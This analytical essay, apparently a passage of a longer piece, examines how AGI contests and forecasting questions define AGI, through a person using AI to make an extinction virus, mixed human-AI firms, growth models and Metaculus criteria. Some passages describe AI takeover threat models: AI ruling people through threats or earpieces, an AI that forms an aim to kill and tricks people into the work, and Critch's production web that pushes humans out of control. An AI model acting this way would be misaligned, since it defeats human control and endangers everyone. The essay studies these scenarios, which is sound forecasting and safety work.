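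In January 2026, Cotra thought that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview with them both. He put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, gave a median estimate of 50 years, and allowed a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Much of their disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, and AI companies are improving software quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also a serious obstacle. A human hand is extremely sensitive and heals when cut, and a human body can work for decades, whereas a robot may need repairs after a few days. He expects firms to buy specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and hire people for the rest, because this would be cheaper than building a machine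 that does everything. He also doubts that AI would know enough to run a chip factory. Much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down, and he suspects people might need decades to restart the industry if all its workers disappeared. Cotra replies that companies will profit from training AI on such work, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could learn the rest from textbooks and by trial and error.

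A bet on whether AI had become self-sufficient would be hard to settle, since nobody can remove all the people to check. Cotra suggests mapping the production of AI and tracking how many people it still needs. She guesses that it now needs tens of millions. A judge could follow that number as it fell, and a forecaster could predict when it would drop below a million or a thousand. But she expects a period when people still do miscellaneous tasks throughout the system and nobody is sure how hard those people would be to replace.

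These intermediate numbers matter because AI could take over without being self-sufficient. It might keep control while people did its physical work under threat, for pay or without knowing whom they served. Lee agrees that, a decade or more before robots could replace people, AI could in theory run a society by telling them what to do through earpieces, though he hopes they would refuse. Cotra accepts that the milestone would come too late to warn of such a takeover, and says nobody should wait for it before adopting safety measures.

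Cotra's milestone would also come too late for catastrophes that people cause with AI. If the virus in the reader's case killed everyone, the power stations would fail within weeks or months and the AI would stop running, so the milestone would never be reached.

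## When a person uses a narrow system to cause a catastrophe

The virus case, in which someone wipes out humanity with a virus they could not have made without AI, is a good test of what the Future Fund meant by AI systems that "power" a transformation. There is a simple argument that this case counts as AGI:

1. AGI has arrived if AI systems power a transformation as profound as the one that would follow if cheap AI could replace all human labour.
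2. Human extinction is a transformation of that kind.
3. In the virus case, AI powered human extinction.
4. Therefore, in the virus case, AGI has arrived.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject one of them. The premises about transformation and extinction come from the fund's definition, so the only one left to dispute is that AI powered the extinction. The extinction clause refers to "causing human extinction", so the AI must still be the cause, and the clause doesn't settle whether it was.

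### Beckstead's answer

The reader, posting as finnhambly, raised the case with the organisers on 1 November 2022. The reader doubted that it should count and guessed that the organisers meant to include AI only if it could act more or less autonomously. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) has five authors, but only Beckstead signed the reply, posted the same day. He would not count the virus case, but he would "probably" count one in which the AI "somehow formed the intention" to cause the catastrophe and then developed and released the pathogen "without human direction". He would do so even if the AI could not yet produce as much as a fully automated economy. He admitted that the point was subtle and that he had not expressed it perfectly.

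Beckstead didn't say where the argument went wrong. He could not consistently reject the parts that were already in the definition, so he must have denied that AI powered the extinction, even though the extinction could not have happened without it. On his reading, AI powers a catastrophe only if it also acts with some independence from people, but the announcement doesn't include that condition.

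Under its own terms, the fund could change the rules until 7 October and only clarify them after that. An entrant who had spent five weeks on a forecast that included catastrophes of this kind could fairly have complained that the reply changed the rules. The dispute never arose, because the fund's team resigned within two weeks.

Beckstead made a similar distinction elsewhere in the contest. In October a commenter called elifland asked whether the proposition on "loss of control" separated misalignment, where AI pursues aims its makers did not intend, from misuse, where a person directs it to do harm. One of elifland's examples was an AGI that faithfully serves someone whose values give no weight to animal suffering, and so locks in a worthless or terrible future. Beckstead said this would not count, though it "would be a really big deal". He apparently wanted the contest to be about what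 AI might do against people's wishes. But the announcement had also named the misuse of AI by powerful people as a formidable new problem for humanity, and none of the contest's three propositions covered it.

### Whether the catastrophe needed the AI

If AI powers every event that would not have happened without it, the virus case counts as AGI. But this definition also includes too many other cases, because every event depends on a vast number of things. The attacker could not have made the virus without electricity either.

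A commenter called TruePath had pointed out the problem the day after the announcement, when discussing the proposition about extinction "due to loss of control of AGI". Suppose AGI is likely by 2070 and seems reliable, so governments give it important military roles. Suppose also that there is a good chance of a ruinous nuclear war before 2070, with or without AGI. If the war comes, AGI will almost certainly be involved, because the people who launch the weapons will have relied on intelligence it gathered, or because it controlled some of the weapons. An entrant could then raise the probability of a catastrophe "due to" AGI by arguing that nuclear war is likely. TruePath promised, half in jest, to submit such arguments unless the fund clarified what kind of causation it meant.

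Whether a narrow system was a but-for cause of a catastrophe can also depend on how the judge describes the catastrophe. Suppose a program that sorts satellite images mistakes a weather balloon for a missile, and a nuclear war follows. If the judge asks about this particular war, which began on a Tuesday after a false alarm, the program was a but-for cause. But so was nearly every earlier event, since small changes years before would have put different officers on duty. If the judge asks about "a nuclear war before 2070", and the two countries would have fought within a few years anyway, the program was not a but-for cause.

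TruePath suggested comparing the chance of extinction if AGI exists with the chance overall. This is better, because a technology that is merely present during a disaster doesn't change the chance. But the comparison requires someone to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Another commenter, David Johnston, noticed that "drastically" limiting humanity's potential already implies a comparison with some other future, and that the fund had not specified which one.

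A judge could also ask whether another tool would have worked. If ten companies sell models that could each have supplied the missing step, no single model was a but-for cause of the catastrophe, although AI as a whole may have been. If a corrupt expert would have supplied the step for money, AI as a whole was not a but-for cause either. The answer depends on which substitutes the judge counts and how long the attacker would have kept looking.

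Whether an attacker needed a system has little to do with whether the system is general or even very capable. A but-for test partly measures how few other resources the attacker had. Someone working alone may need even a mediocre program, while a government that employs a thousand scientists may be able to carry out the same attack without the help of an excellent one.

### What a trial can establish

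The reader stipulated that the attacker could not have made the virus without AI. In practice this would be very hard to establish. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that illustrates the difficulty. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on work that could be misused. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading language models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that companies add for safety.

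The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

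Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to succeed. Fewer succeeded, so the trial was too small and had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. Its other results suggest that the models gave some help. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the language-model group completed 21 of them. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times the rate without AI (range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, so ordinary videos may have been a partial substitute for the models.

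Even an exact success ratio would not tell a judge whether a particular person needed the AI. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. Of every 100 people who use it, ten succeed, but five of those would have succeeded anyway, so the AI was a but-for cause in only half of the successes. More generally, suppose people with AI succeed *R* times as often as people without it, where *R* is at least 1, and AI never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded. Then the share of successes that needed the AI is

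1 − 1/*R*

The share is about 30% if *R* is 1.42, the trial's pooled estimate before rounding, and about 62% if *R* is 2.62, the top of the range. To conclude that a given success more likely than not needed AI, a judge would need a ratio above 2, which the trial neither establishes nor rules out.

An average over novices also doesn't apply to every possible attacker. An expert might need no help or might get much more out of a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, and newer models or better tools could change the figures. Even with better figures, a catastrophe would still be a single event caused by one attacker, with no comparison group of attackers who lacked the model.

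If everyone died, there would also be nobody to settle the question. A commenter asked how the fund could use fair betting odds when a winning bet on extinction would never pay. Beckstead agreed that the odds should be roughly those an observer outside the world would give. This gives the probabilities a clear meaning, but the criterion in a real contract must rely on evidence that survivors could find.

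### Free human acts in the law

Criminal courts also have to choose among many but-for causes. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, discusses the English case of *Hughes*, in which an unlicensed and uninsured driver was driving carefully when an exhausted motorist, high on heroin, swerved into his path and died. The motorist would not have died if the unlicensed driver had stayed at home, but the Supreme Court held that the unlicensed driver had not caused the death because there was nothing to criticise in how he drove.

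The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that one person is normally relieved of responsibility for a harm if a second person exploits a situation the first created, through a free, deliberate and informed act, and the two are not acting together. The House of Lords endorsed this rule in *Kennedy (No 2)*, where an addict had injected himself with a drug. Because he chose to do so, the defendant had not caused the injection.

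This rule supports Beckstead's answer in the virus case, because the AI supplied a capability that a person then freely and knowingly used to kill. Most people would probably find that answer natural. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology to argue that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, choice and abnormality, are empirically well founded. According to *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré also claimed that the line between a cause and a "mere condition" is often a matter of fact, not legal policy. If so, the judge of a bet could look for that line without deciding what would be fair.

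Abnormality is less helpful for deciding whether the AI system caused the catastrophe. People say that a dropped match caused a fire, though the fire also needed oxygen, because dropped matches are unusual and oxygen is everywhere. AI that assists in a laboratory may seem unusual at first, but once every laboratory has it, people may come to see it as a background condition, like oxygen. Whether the same system counts as the cause of a catastrophe could therefore depend on how common such systems are at the time.

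The rule about free acts also fails to explain several decisions in its own field. If a suspect hides behind a hostage and a police officer kills the hostage while shooting back, the suspect remains responsible even though the officer acted voluntarily. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over her former partner, who endured months of constant pain before he requested and lawfully received euthanasia in Belgium. The Court of Appeal ruled that a jury could find that she had caused his death, even though he had thought carefully about his decision. The jury did not convict her of murder.

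*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers the philosopher Joel Feinberg's approach, on which one person can cause another's voluntary act. The first person's responsibility depends on how strong a push the second needed and how predictable the reaction was. Someone who already wanted to kill everyone and asked a model for help needed no push, so that person is responsible for the killing. If a model spent months persuading an ordinary technician to do it, the model would be partly responsible. This approach seems right, but it treats responsibility as a matter of degree, which makes it hard to apply to a bet that has to resolve yes or no.

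A more basic difficulty with borrowing the rule is that courts use it to decide which people to hold responsible, and "power" need not imply responsibility. Wind powers a mill even though the miller freely decides when to grind. If a free human choice always prevented AI from powering what followed, AI would also not power an economic boom that resulted from managers freely choosing to replace their staff with $25 programs. Someone applying the definition could avoid this by using the rule only for catastrophes, but the definition gives no reason to treat catastrophes and booms differently.

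The principle that *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds in *Hughes* is more promising. A person is responsible for a harm only if their conduct created the kind of risk that the law they broke was meant to prevent. Similarly, a judge could say that AI powers a catastrophe only if the catastrophe resulted from the kind of ability that the criterion was meant to detect. If the criterion was meant to detect broad or independent ability, a virus-design program used by a murderer would not meet it. But the judge would have to know what AGI was before applying the test, so the test cannot define AGI.

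### How much the person does

Beckstead's reply covers two extreme cases. In one, a person does everything except a piece that AI supplies. In the other, AI does everything, including forming the aim. The table adds intermediate cases, all of which needed AI for the catastrophe to happen, and shows the results of three tests for whether AI powered the catastrophe.

| What happens | Beckstead's reply | No person chose the aim | AI did most of the work | No free and informed human act followed |
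| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI supplies one missing piece, and a person does the rest | no | no | no | no |
| A person chooses the aim, AI draws up the plan, and people carry it out | not covered | no | no | no |
| A person chooses the aim, AI plans and makes the virus, and a person releases it | not covered | no | yes | no |
| A person gives one order, and AI does everything else | not covered | no | yes | yes |
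| AI forms the aim and tricks people into doing the work | not covered | yes | no | yes |
| AI forms the aim and does everything | probably yes | yes | yes | yes |

The tests give the same results for the two cases Beckstead considered, so we cannot tell from his answers which test he was using. They give different results for most of the other cases. If the test is whether the AI does most of the work, the result first changes when the AI makes the virus as well as planning the attack. If the test is whether any free human act follows the AI's part, the result changes when the AI also takes over the release. If the test is whether a person chose the aim, the result changes only when the AI forms the aim itself.

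Whether a person or a machine carries out the release is a poor criterion for AGI, because the release may be a tiny part of the work and who does it is little evidence of how capable the system is.

Beckstead's wording best fits the test about aims, which separates misuse from loss of control, as the fund wanted to do. The test works less well for judging whether AGI exists. It counts a system that can carry out the entire project after a single order as AGI if the system forms the aim itself, but not if its owner gives the order, even though the system may be almost identical in both cases. A system that can do all the work on request is already far more capable than one that supplies a missing piece, regardless of who wanted the result.

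A test based on who does the work reflects this difference in ability, but a narrow system might still pass it. For example, an automated laboratory might be able to design, make and release a virus and do nothing else. An AI that tricked people into doing the work would fail the test, even though deceiving many different people might require broader abilities than laboratory work does.

A narrow system could also cause a catastrophe that neither it nor any person intended. Suppose researchers ask a narrow program for a medicine, overlook an error it makes, and the product kills everyone. This counts as AGI if the condition is only that no person chose the outcome, but not if the AI must have intended it. Beckstead's wording suggests that the AI must have intended it, which is also the more sensible condition, since a fatal mistake is not a sign of general intelligence.

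### The same case under other definitions

Under Open Philanthropy's definition, whether AGI has been developed depends on which tasks people can train AI to do and at what cost. A person using a narrow system to cause a catastrophe would not change the answer, even if the catastrophe were a virus that killed everyone.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI gives a different result. One of his conditions requires only that a technology with AI at its centre be the most significant driver of a transition as large as the industrial revolution, even if people direct the technology. The virus case could therefore still qualify despite the human murderer. It is hard to argue that extinction is less significant than the industrial revolution, though one might object that it is an ending and not a transition.

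The answer would then depend on how much AI contributed. If a specialised program did nearly all the design work and had no real substitute, one could plausibly call it the most significant driver of the catastrophe. The program would then count as transformative AI, even though Beckstead would not count it as AGI. If a chatbot only answered the one question the attacker was stuck on, the catastrophe would not have happened without it, but it would hardly be the main driver.

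## When people and many AI systems together transform an economy

The reader's other case was a company that combines people with many AI technologies and transforms the world. This case is closer than the virus case to how firms already work, so forecasters are more likely to have to judge it. Under the reader's rule, such a transformation should count as AGI only if the company's AI systems, taken together, are as general as a single AGI would be.

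Beckstead never said whether he agreed. His reply quoted only the question about the virus, and the reader thanked him without bringing up the company again.

### What stops when the people leave

To apply the reader's rule, a judge has to separate what the AI systems can do by themselves from what people do with them. One way is to imagine that all of a company's employees leave, and ask which tasks would continue. Suppose a drug company has 300 employees and 40 AI systems. If the employees left, the AI systems would still propose molecules, predict side effects and order supplies, but nobody would repair the incubators, negotiate with hospitals or decide which disease to work on next.

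The judge should count tasks rather than check whether the company can still produce anything after the people or the AI systems are removed. If the law requires a pharmacist to sign for every batch, sales stop on the day she leaves, even if AI does everything else. Sales might also stop if the people stayed and the AI systems were switched off. These results would only confirm that the company needed both people and AI.

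Only the company's own staff should leave in this test. If suppliers and power-station workers left too, it would become Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, which every existing company would fail. The test must also last long enough for something unusual to happen, because a warehouse might run smoothly without people for a week and then halt when a supplier goes bankrupt. Finally, the AI systems should have a chance to take over the vacant jobs, because a company may employ people for work that its software could do. The pharmacist's signature is an example if a program could check the batches equally well.

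A company may pass even if its AI is far from general. A firm that only trades shares could lose all its staff and keep running on a few narrow programs. Passing shows that AI can do that company's work unaided, which is good evidence of generality only if the work is very varied. For a company with a narrower business, the judge could also require, for example, that its AI systems be able to enter an unrelated industry without hiring anyone.

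It is less clear whether setting the company's aims counts as one of its tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) distinguishes three roles people can have in research. Participants carry out some steps, so the work may have to wait for them. Others guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, and others monitor it so that they can intervene if something looks dangerous. A judge could remove these groups one at a time. If the participants leave and no task stops, the AI systems can do the work unaided. If the people who guide the work also leave, and the systems go on to choose new projects of their own, they are also self-directed. The reader's rule concerns generality, so it seems fair to leave the people who set the aims in place.

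### Drexler's AI services

Drexler describes an economy that would do well on this test. In his "comprehensive AI services" model, many services each do one kind of work, such as translating or designing circuits, and no single machine does everything. Other services break up large requests and pass each part to a suitable service.

A fixed collection of this kind could not handle a request that fell outside every service's abilities. Drexler compares the range of possible tasks to a surface and the services to tiles that cover parts of it. When a task falls in a gap between tiles, a service that develops other services can create a new one to cover it. The first use is slower and costs more, because training the new service takes data and computing power, but later requests of the same kind are cheap. Since the collection can extend itself indefinitely, Drexler concludes that it "constitutes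 general artificial intelligence". In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the C for "comprehensive" in the model's initials "does the work of the G in AGI". He avoids the term AGI because people usually take it to mean a single agent.

If people left this economy, research into better AI would continue, because Drexler regards human participation in that research as optional. Some other work would stop. He expects people to remain closely involved in medical research, for instance, where law and ethics require them to oversee experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients. Most of that work would stop because the AI systems weren't permitted to do it without people, rather than because they were unable to, so the stoppage would not be evidence that the AI is narrow.

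If the people who set the aims left as well, the services would have only their old instructions to follow. Drexler thinks people will keep setting the aims. Competition will push them to let machines make decisions that must be made fast, such as those involved in intercepting a missile, but large strategic decisions are rarely so urgent. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, even though it provides for a very fast response to an attack. And a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a person can choose quickly. Drexler's economy would therefore satisfy the reader's rule while remaining under human direction.

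### AI that automates research

PASTA covers less, since it automates only research and invention. It could be one system or many. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky imagines some AI systems writing papers, others criticising designs, and "manager" systems dividing up the work. He expects companies to sell separate products that help human researchers, rather than anyone building all this as one project. At some point, the products together would be able to do everything in research that used to need a person. PASTA would therefore begin with people and AI systems working together, somewhat like the reader's mixed company.

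By definition, PASTA can do every research task without people, but nurseries, courts and restaurants would still need their staff. Whether PASTA is as general as an AGI depends on how varied research is. A scientist has to read other people's work, judge which problems are worth solving, design and run experiments, and recognise when a result is wrong. A single system that could do all of this could probably learn most office jobs, but a set of systems that had each learned only one part might not. Karnofsky says that PASTA might be narrower than AGI.

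PASTA therefore gives some indication of how Beckstead would have judged the company. He thought PASTA would probably count as AGI, because it would probably transform the economy enough. If PASTA can be narrower than AGI, he can't have accepted the reader's rule in full. But PASTA needs no people to do research, so we can't infer from this what he would have said about a company whose employees still did an essential part of the work.

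### The production web

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes how AI might gradually replace the people in an economy. In this story, companies buy software that helps managers, and the managers find that it can do almost all of their work. Firms that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms, in industries such as construction, utilities and manufacturing, increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace all the workers at most of these firms.

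Early in the story, nearly every task would stop if the people left, but later almost none would. The firms still have boards of directors, but the directors are overwhelmed and cannot tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. If they resigned, the firms would carry on. The removal test is useful here because an organisation chart would still show people in charge of every company.

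The story ends with human extinction, which no one intends, after the companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen that machines don't need. Critch gives other versions in which software replaces the engineers before the managers, or the banks automate themselves instead of being bypassed, and the result is the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His everyday example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He adds that people could describe the extinction by saying that many agents contributed and none was primarily responsible, or that competitive pressure gradually excluded humans from control. Neither description identifies an AI system that caused the extinction.

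In the virus case, Beckstead would probably have counted an AI that formed the intention to kill as AGI. No AI in the production web has that intention, but the web would still meet his definition well before the extinction, because machines would already have taken over most of the economy.

Drexler thinks competition will not bring about the production web. He and Critch both expect firms to automate whatever slows them down, but they disagree about whether high-level decisions do. Drexler's argument holds as long as a person can choose among the options quickly and understand them well enough for the choice to matter. A director who has the authority to approve one of five plans but can't evaluate them has little control. Neither writer has evidence from an economy of this kind, so a forecaster can't assume that people will keep setting the aims or that they won't.

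The removal test doesn't settle this disagreement, because it measures how much AI can do without people, not whether people could stop it. If every firm in the web faithfully served its shareholders and stopped whenever they asked, the firms' tasks would still continue after the people left, just as they would in Critch's version.

### How partial automation could transform an economy

Full replacement of workers would obviously change the economy. Korinek represents it with an equation in which output is

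*Y* = *A* F(*K*, *L* + *M*)

where *A* is technology, *K* is ordinary capital such as buildings, *L* is labour and *M* is machines that can do anything a worker can. Because machines are simply added to labour, firms can always build more of whatever is scarce. He contrasts this with the industrial age, when labour was the bottleneck because the number of workers grew slowly.

AI could also transform an economy in which people remain a bottleneck. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which Beckstead cited in his announcement. This section gives a much simpler version of their analysis.

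Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks and 100 workers, with ten workers on each task. Each worker does one unit of work, so the economy gets ten units of every task. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, as a car factory can't make up for missing engines with extra tyres. Economists measure how easily one thing can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. It is zero if no replacement is possible. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task, the same average that Fourati applied to test scores:

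*Y* = 10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + … + 1/*x*₁₀)

With ten units of every task, each fraction is 1/10, they add up to 1, and output is 10.

Now suppose AI takes over five of the tasks and does as much of them as anyone could want, at negligible cost. Their amounts become enormous, so their fractions shrink to almost nothing. The 50 workers who did them move to the other five tasks, which now have 20 workers each. The remaining fractions add up to 5 × 1/20, or 0.25, and output is 10/0.25 = 40, four times the original. If AI takes over nine tasks, all 100 workers do the tenth. The only remaining fraction is 1/100, and output is 1,000, a hundred times the original.

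The same reasoning works for any share *b* of tasks that AI automates. The number of fractions in the sum is multiplied by 1 − *b*. Each remaining task has 1/(1 − *b*) times as many workers, so its fraction is also multiplied by 1 − *b*. The sum is therefore multiplied by (1 − *b*)², and output by 1/(1 − *b*)².

If tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, output equals the amount of the scarcest task. Automation then helps only by freeing workers to do that task, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *b*). If those workers can't switch tasks, perhaps because accountants cannot retrain as nurses, output doesn't rise.

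| Share of tasks automated | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | No substitution, workers move | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay | No substitution, workers stay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 2 times | no change |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times | 10 times | no change |
| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 100 times | no change |

Korinek says that output in advanced countries has grown about 20-fold since the industrial revolution. To match that in the model, AI would have to automate about 78% of tasks if the elasticity is 0.5 and workers can move, or 95% if tasks can't substitute for one another. So AI could transform the economy that much while people still did 5% to 22% of tasks, and everyone would still have a job if all workers could move to the remaining tasks.

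Wages would also behave differently than under full replacement. Korinek expects them to collapse once machines can do all work. In the partial model, the automated tasks cost nothing, so if firms compete, all income goes to the people who do the remaining tasks, and their pay rises with output. A boom with rapidly rising wages would therefore suggest that AI still could not do some essential work. However, if a few companies controlled the AI, they could keep much of the gain. People who couldn't move to the remaining tasks would earn nothing in either case.

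The model also confirms that the removal test should count tasks. If all the workers left, none of their tasks would get done and total output would be zero, whether AI does 10% of the tasks or 99%.

### What the model leaves out

The figures are too simplified to be forecasts. The model assumes that AI costs nothing to run and is never limited by a shortage of energy, land or raw materials. It treats all tasks as equally important and all workers as equally good at each of them. It leaves out new tasks, although people have usually found new kinds of work when machines took over old ones. The results also depend heavily on the elasticity, which is set to 0.5 here only for illustration. If it were 0.8, automating half of all tasks would multiply output by 32 instead of four.

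The model also contains no dates. A hundredfold increase over ten years is growth of 58% a year. Over 30 years it is about 17%, and over a century it is less than 5%. The same increase could therefore meet both the 10% and 30% growth thresholds, only the lower one, or neither, depending on how long it takes.

The model's most serious omission may be time. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, concedes that his forecasts of rapid progress would be in trouble if AI could automate only 99% of what science needs, because the remaining 1% could hold everything up. For example, AI might propose experiments but be unable to run them, or run them but have to wait for regulators. In the model, 99% automation raises output at least a hundredfold as long as people can move to the last 1%. But extra people don't speed up some tasks. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five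 years takes five years no matter how many doctors join it. The pessimistic last column of the table applies to such tasks.

Karnofsky also points out that this affects surveys. If respondents gave dates for machines that can do almost every task, such machines could arrive on those dates and still have a much smaller effect than full automation.

He replies to the worry about bottlenecks that AI might need to fully automate only a few activities. If it could improve and build computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, each would help produce more of the others. Energy, materials and computing power could then grow explosively, even if hospitals and schools hardly changed. This is plausible, but economic statistics might understate such a transformation. When goods become abundant but are poor substitutes for everything else, their prices fall and they make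 up less of total spending, so producing more of them adds little to measured growth. In that case, Beckstead's advice to look at overall weirdness would be more useful than any growth threshold.

### Measuring only the work that AI speeds up

People who measure only the work that AI speeds up can easily overestimate its effect on everything else. Suppose a software company needs 100 hours of work for each release, with 40 spent on coding and 60 on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing.

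If AI makes coding four times as fast, the coding for a release takes ten hours instead of 40. The other work still takes 60, so a release takes 70 hours, and the same team can produce about 43% more releases. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 67%.

Someone who looked only at how fast the company wrote code would wrongly conclude that AI had quadrupled its productivity. Likewise, a large increase in one kind of work is poor evidence of a large transformation of the whole economy.

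### Which definitions count such an economy as AGI

Suppose AI automates nine-tenths of all tasks over 20 years. A separate narrow program does each automated task, and no program can do the remaining tenth. Workers move to that tenth, and output rises a hundredfold, or about 26% a year. This economy has AGI under some definitions but not others.

| Definition or rule | Does it count? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
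| Future Fund's $25 standard | no | no program can do the remaining jobs |
| Future Fund's transformation test | probably | the change is enormous and could not have happened without AI |
| The reader's rule | no | a tenth of all tasks stop if the people leave |
| High-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys | no | machines must do every task |
| Open Philanthropy's contest | probably not | each program does one task, and none can learn the rest |
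| OpenAI's charter | unclear | the answer depends on how one values the work |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | yes | AI is the main driver of a change larger than the industrial revolution |
| Growth of 10% a year | yes | growth is 26% |
| Growth of 30% a year | no | growth is 26% |
| Metaculus's questions on general AI | no | they require a single unified system |

The Future Fund's definition probably covers this boom, but as in the virus case, it is unclear whether AI powers a change that people direct. Managers direct all the programs in this economy, but Beckstead probably wouldn't have excluded the boom for that reason, since he wanted the definition to cover large economic changes. A simpler definition would say that AI powers a boom when it does most of the work, and would have a separate rule for catastrophes.

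The charter's definition is the hardest to apply. It requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and these programs do nine-tenths of the tasks that people used to be paid for. But once a program can do a task for nothing, nobody pays much for it. Almost all spending then goes to the tenth that people still do, so a judge using the new prices could say that AI does hardly any of the economically valuable work, even though it does 90% at the old prices. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which prices to use, and the new ones would be misleading because AI's success lowered the price of the tasks it does. A contract that relied on the charter would need to specify prices from a date before the automation began.

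## How forecasting questions and contracts decide whether AGI exists

A contract can specify which prices to use, but someone still has to decide whether AI does most of the work at those prices. People who write forecasting questions and contracts about AGI have left such decisions to a list of tests, a statement by the system's developer, a committee, a survey of experts, or one named judge. Sometimes they combine several of these. Any of these methods can give a wrong answer even when everyone agrees on what AGI is.

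### Metaculus's two lists of tests

Metaculus has two long-running questions about the arrival of AGI, one on "weakly general" AI and one on "general" AI. Each lists four tests that a single unified system must pass. The weaker list below comes from an early version of the first question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The stronger list comes from a copy of the second question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events.

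| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes text, images and audio |
| Language and knowledge | score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | average at least 90% on exam questions from many subjects |
| Technical problems | match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages | solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems, with only one answer allowed for each |
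| Action | explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions written for people |

In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person without seeing either, and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind. In the adversarial version of the test, judges must try to identify the machine by asking difficult questions that favour the human participants. Winograd schemas test whether a reader knows what a pronoun refers to. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" refers to the piano, but if "wide" is changed to "narrow", "it" refers to the door.

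The weaker tests are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while the stronger ones only have to be possible for some people. Metaculus first called a system that passed the weaker tests "an artificial general intelligence", though it admitted that these tests set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a related question about matching people. It now calls such a system "weakly general", so a machine that counted as AGI under the old title could fail to count under the new one.

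The question on general AI resolves as soon as someone demonstrates that a system passes all four tests, the system's developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could pass them, or a committee decides by majority vote. The committee consists of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses in good faith. In the early version of the weaker question, such a committee votes only if people dispute whether a system has met the criteria.

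The answer is the date on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the verdict comes later. Suppose a company announces a system in 2027, but nobody tests whether it can build a model car until 2030. If it succeeds using abilities that it already had in 2027 and that the company described then, the answer is 2027.

### Passing the tests without being general

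The four tests cover very different abilities, but a system could pass them all and still lack most others. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a betting market on this possibility. Its creator worried that a "rigid model" might qualify even though it could not create truly novel capabilities for itself. Traders put the chance that the question was too weak at 76%, but there were few of them. The creator will settle the market based on whether they feel comfortable calling the system that passes the tests AGI.

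A system may also pass a fair test by luck. The question on general AI accepts a single demonstration of the Turing test if Metaculus's administrators think the test was well designed. Suppose a mediocre system has a 5% chance of fooling the judges in any one test. If researchers run 20 independent tests, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Small changes in wording can make a list of requirements easier to satisfy. The Manifold copy requires a system to score at least 75% in every exam subject and average 90% overall. The wording recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* in March 2026 keeps only the average. The exam has 57 subjects, and each question offers four possible answers. A system with perfect marks in 50 subjects that guessed in the other seven would average about 91%, which is enough to pass only if there is no 75% minimum.

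Some forecasters seem not to expect AGI to transform the economy quickly. In a set of Metaculus questions about the world five years after AGI, the 35 people who forecast economic growth gave a median of 7.4% a year, more than twice the historical average but below Nadella's benchmark of 10%. This is a small group, but their forecasts suggest that someone can expect AGI without expecting a transformation on the scale Beckstead or Karnofsky had in mind.

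### Tests that go out of date

A list of criteria can also become harder to satisfy for reasons unrelated to intelligence. The organisers of the Loebner Prize have discontinued it, so a judge would have to imagine what would have won. The weaker question requires that a system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Modern language models learn from much of the public internet, which contains many more than that, and companies rarely publish all their training data. A model could therefore solve research problems in mathematics without anyone being able to show that it met this condition.

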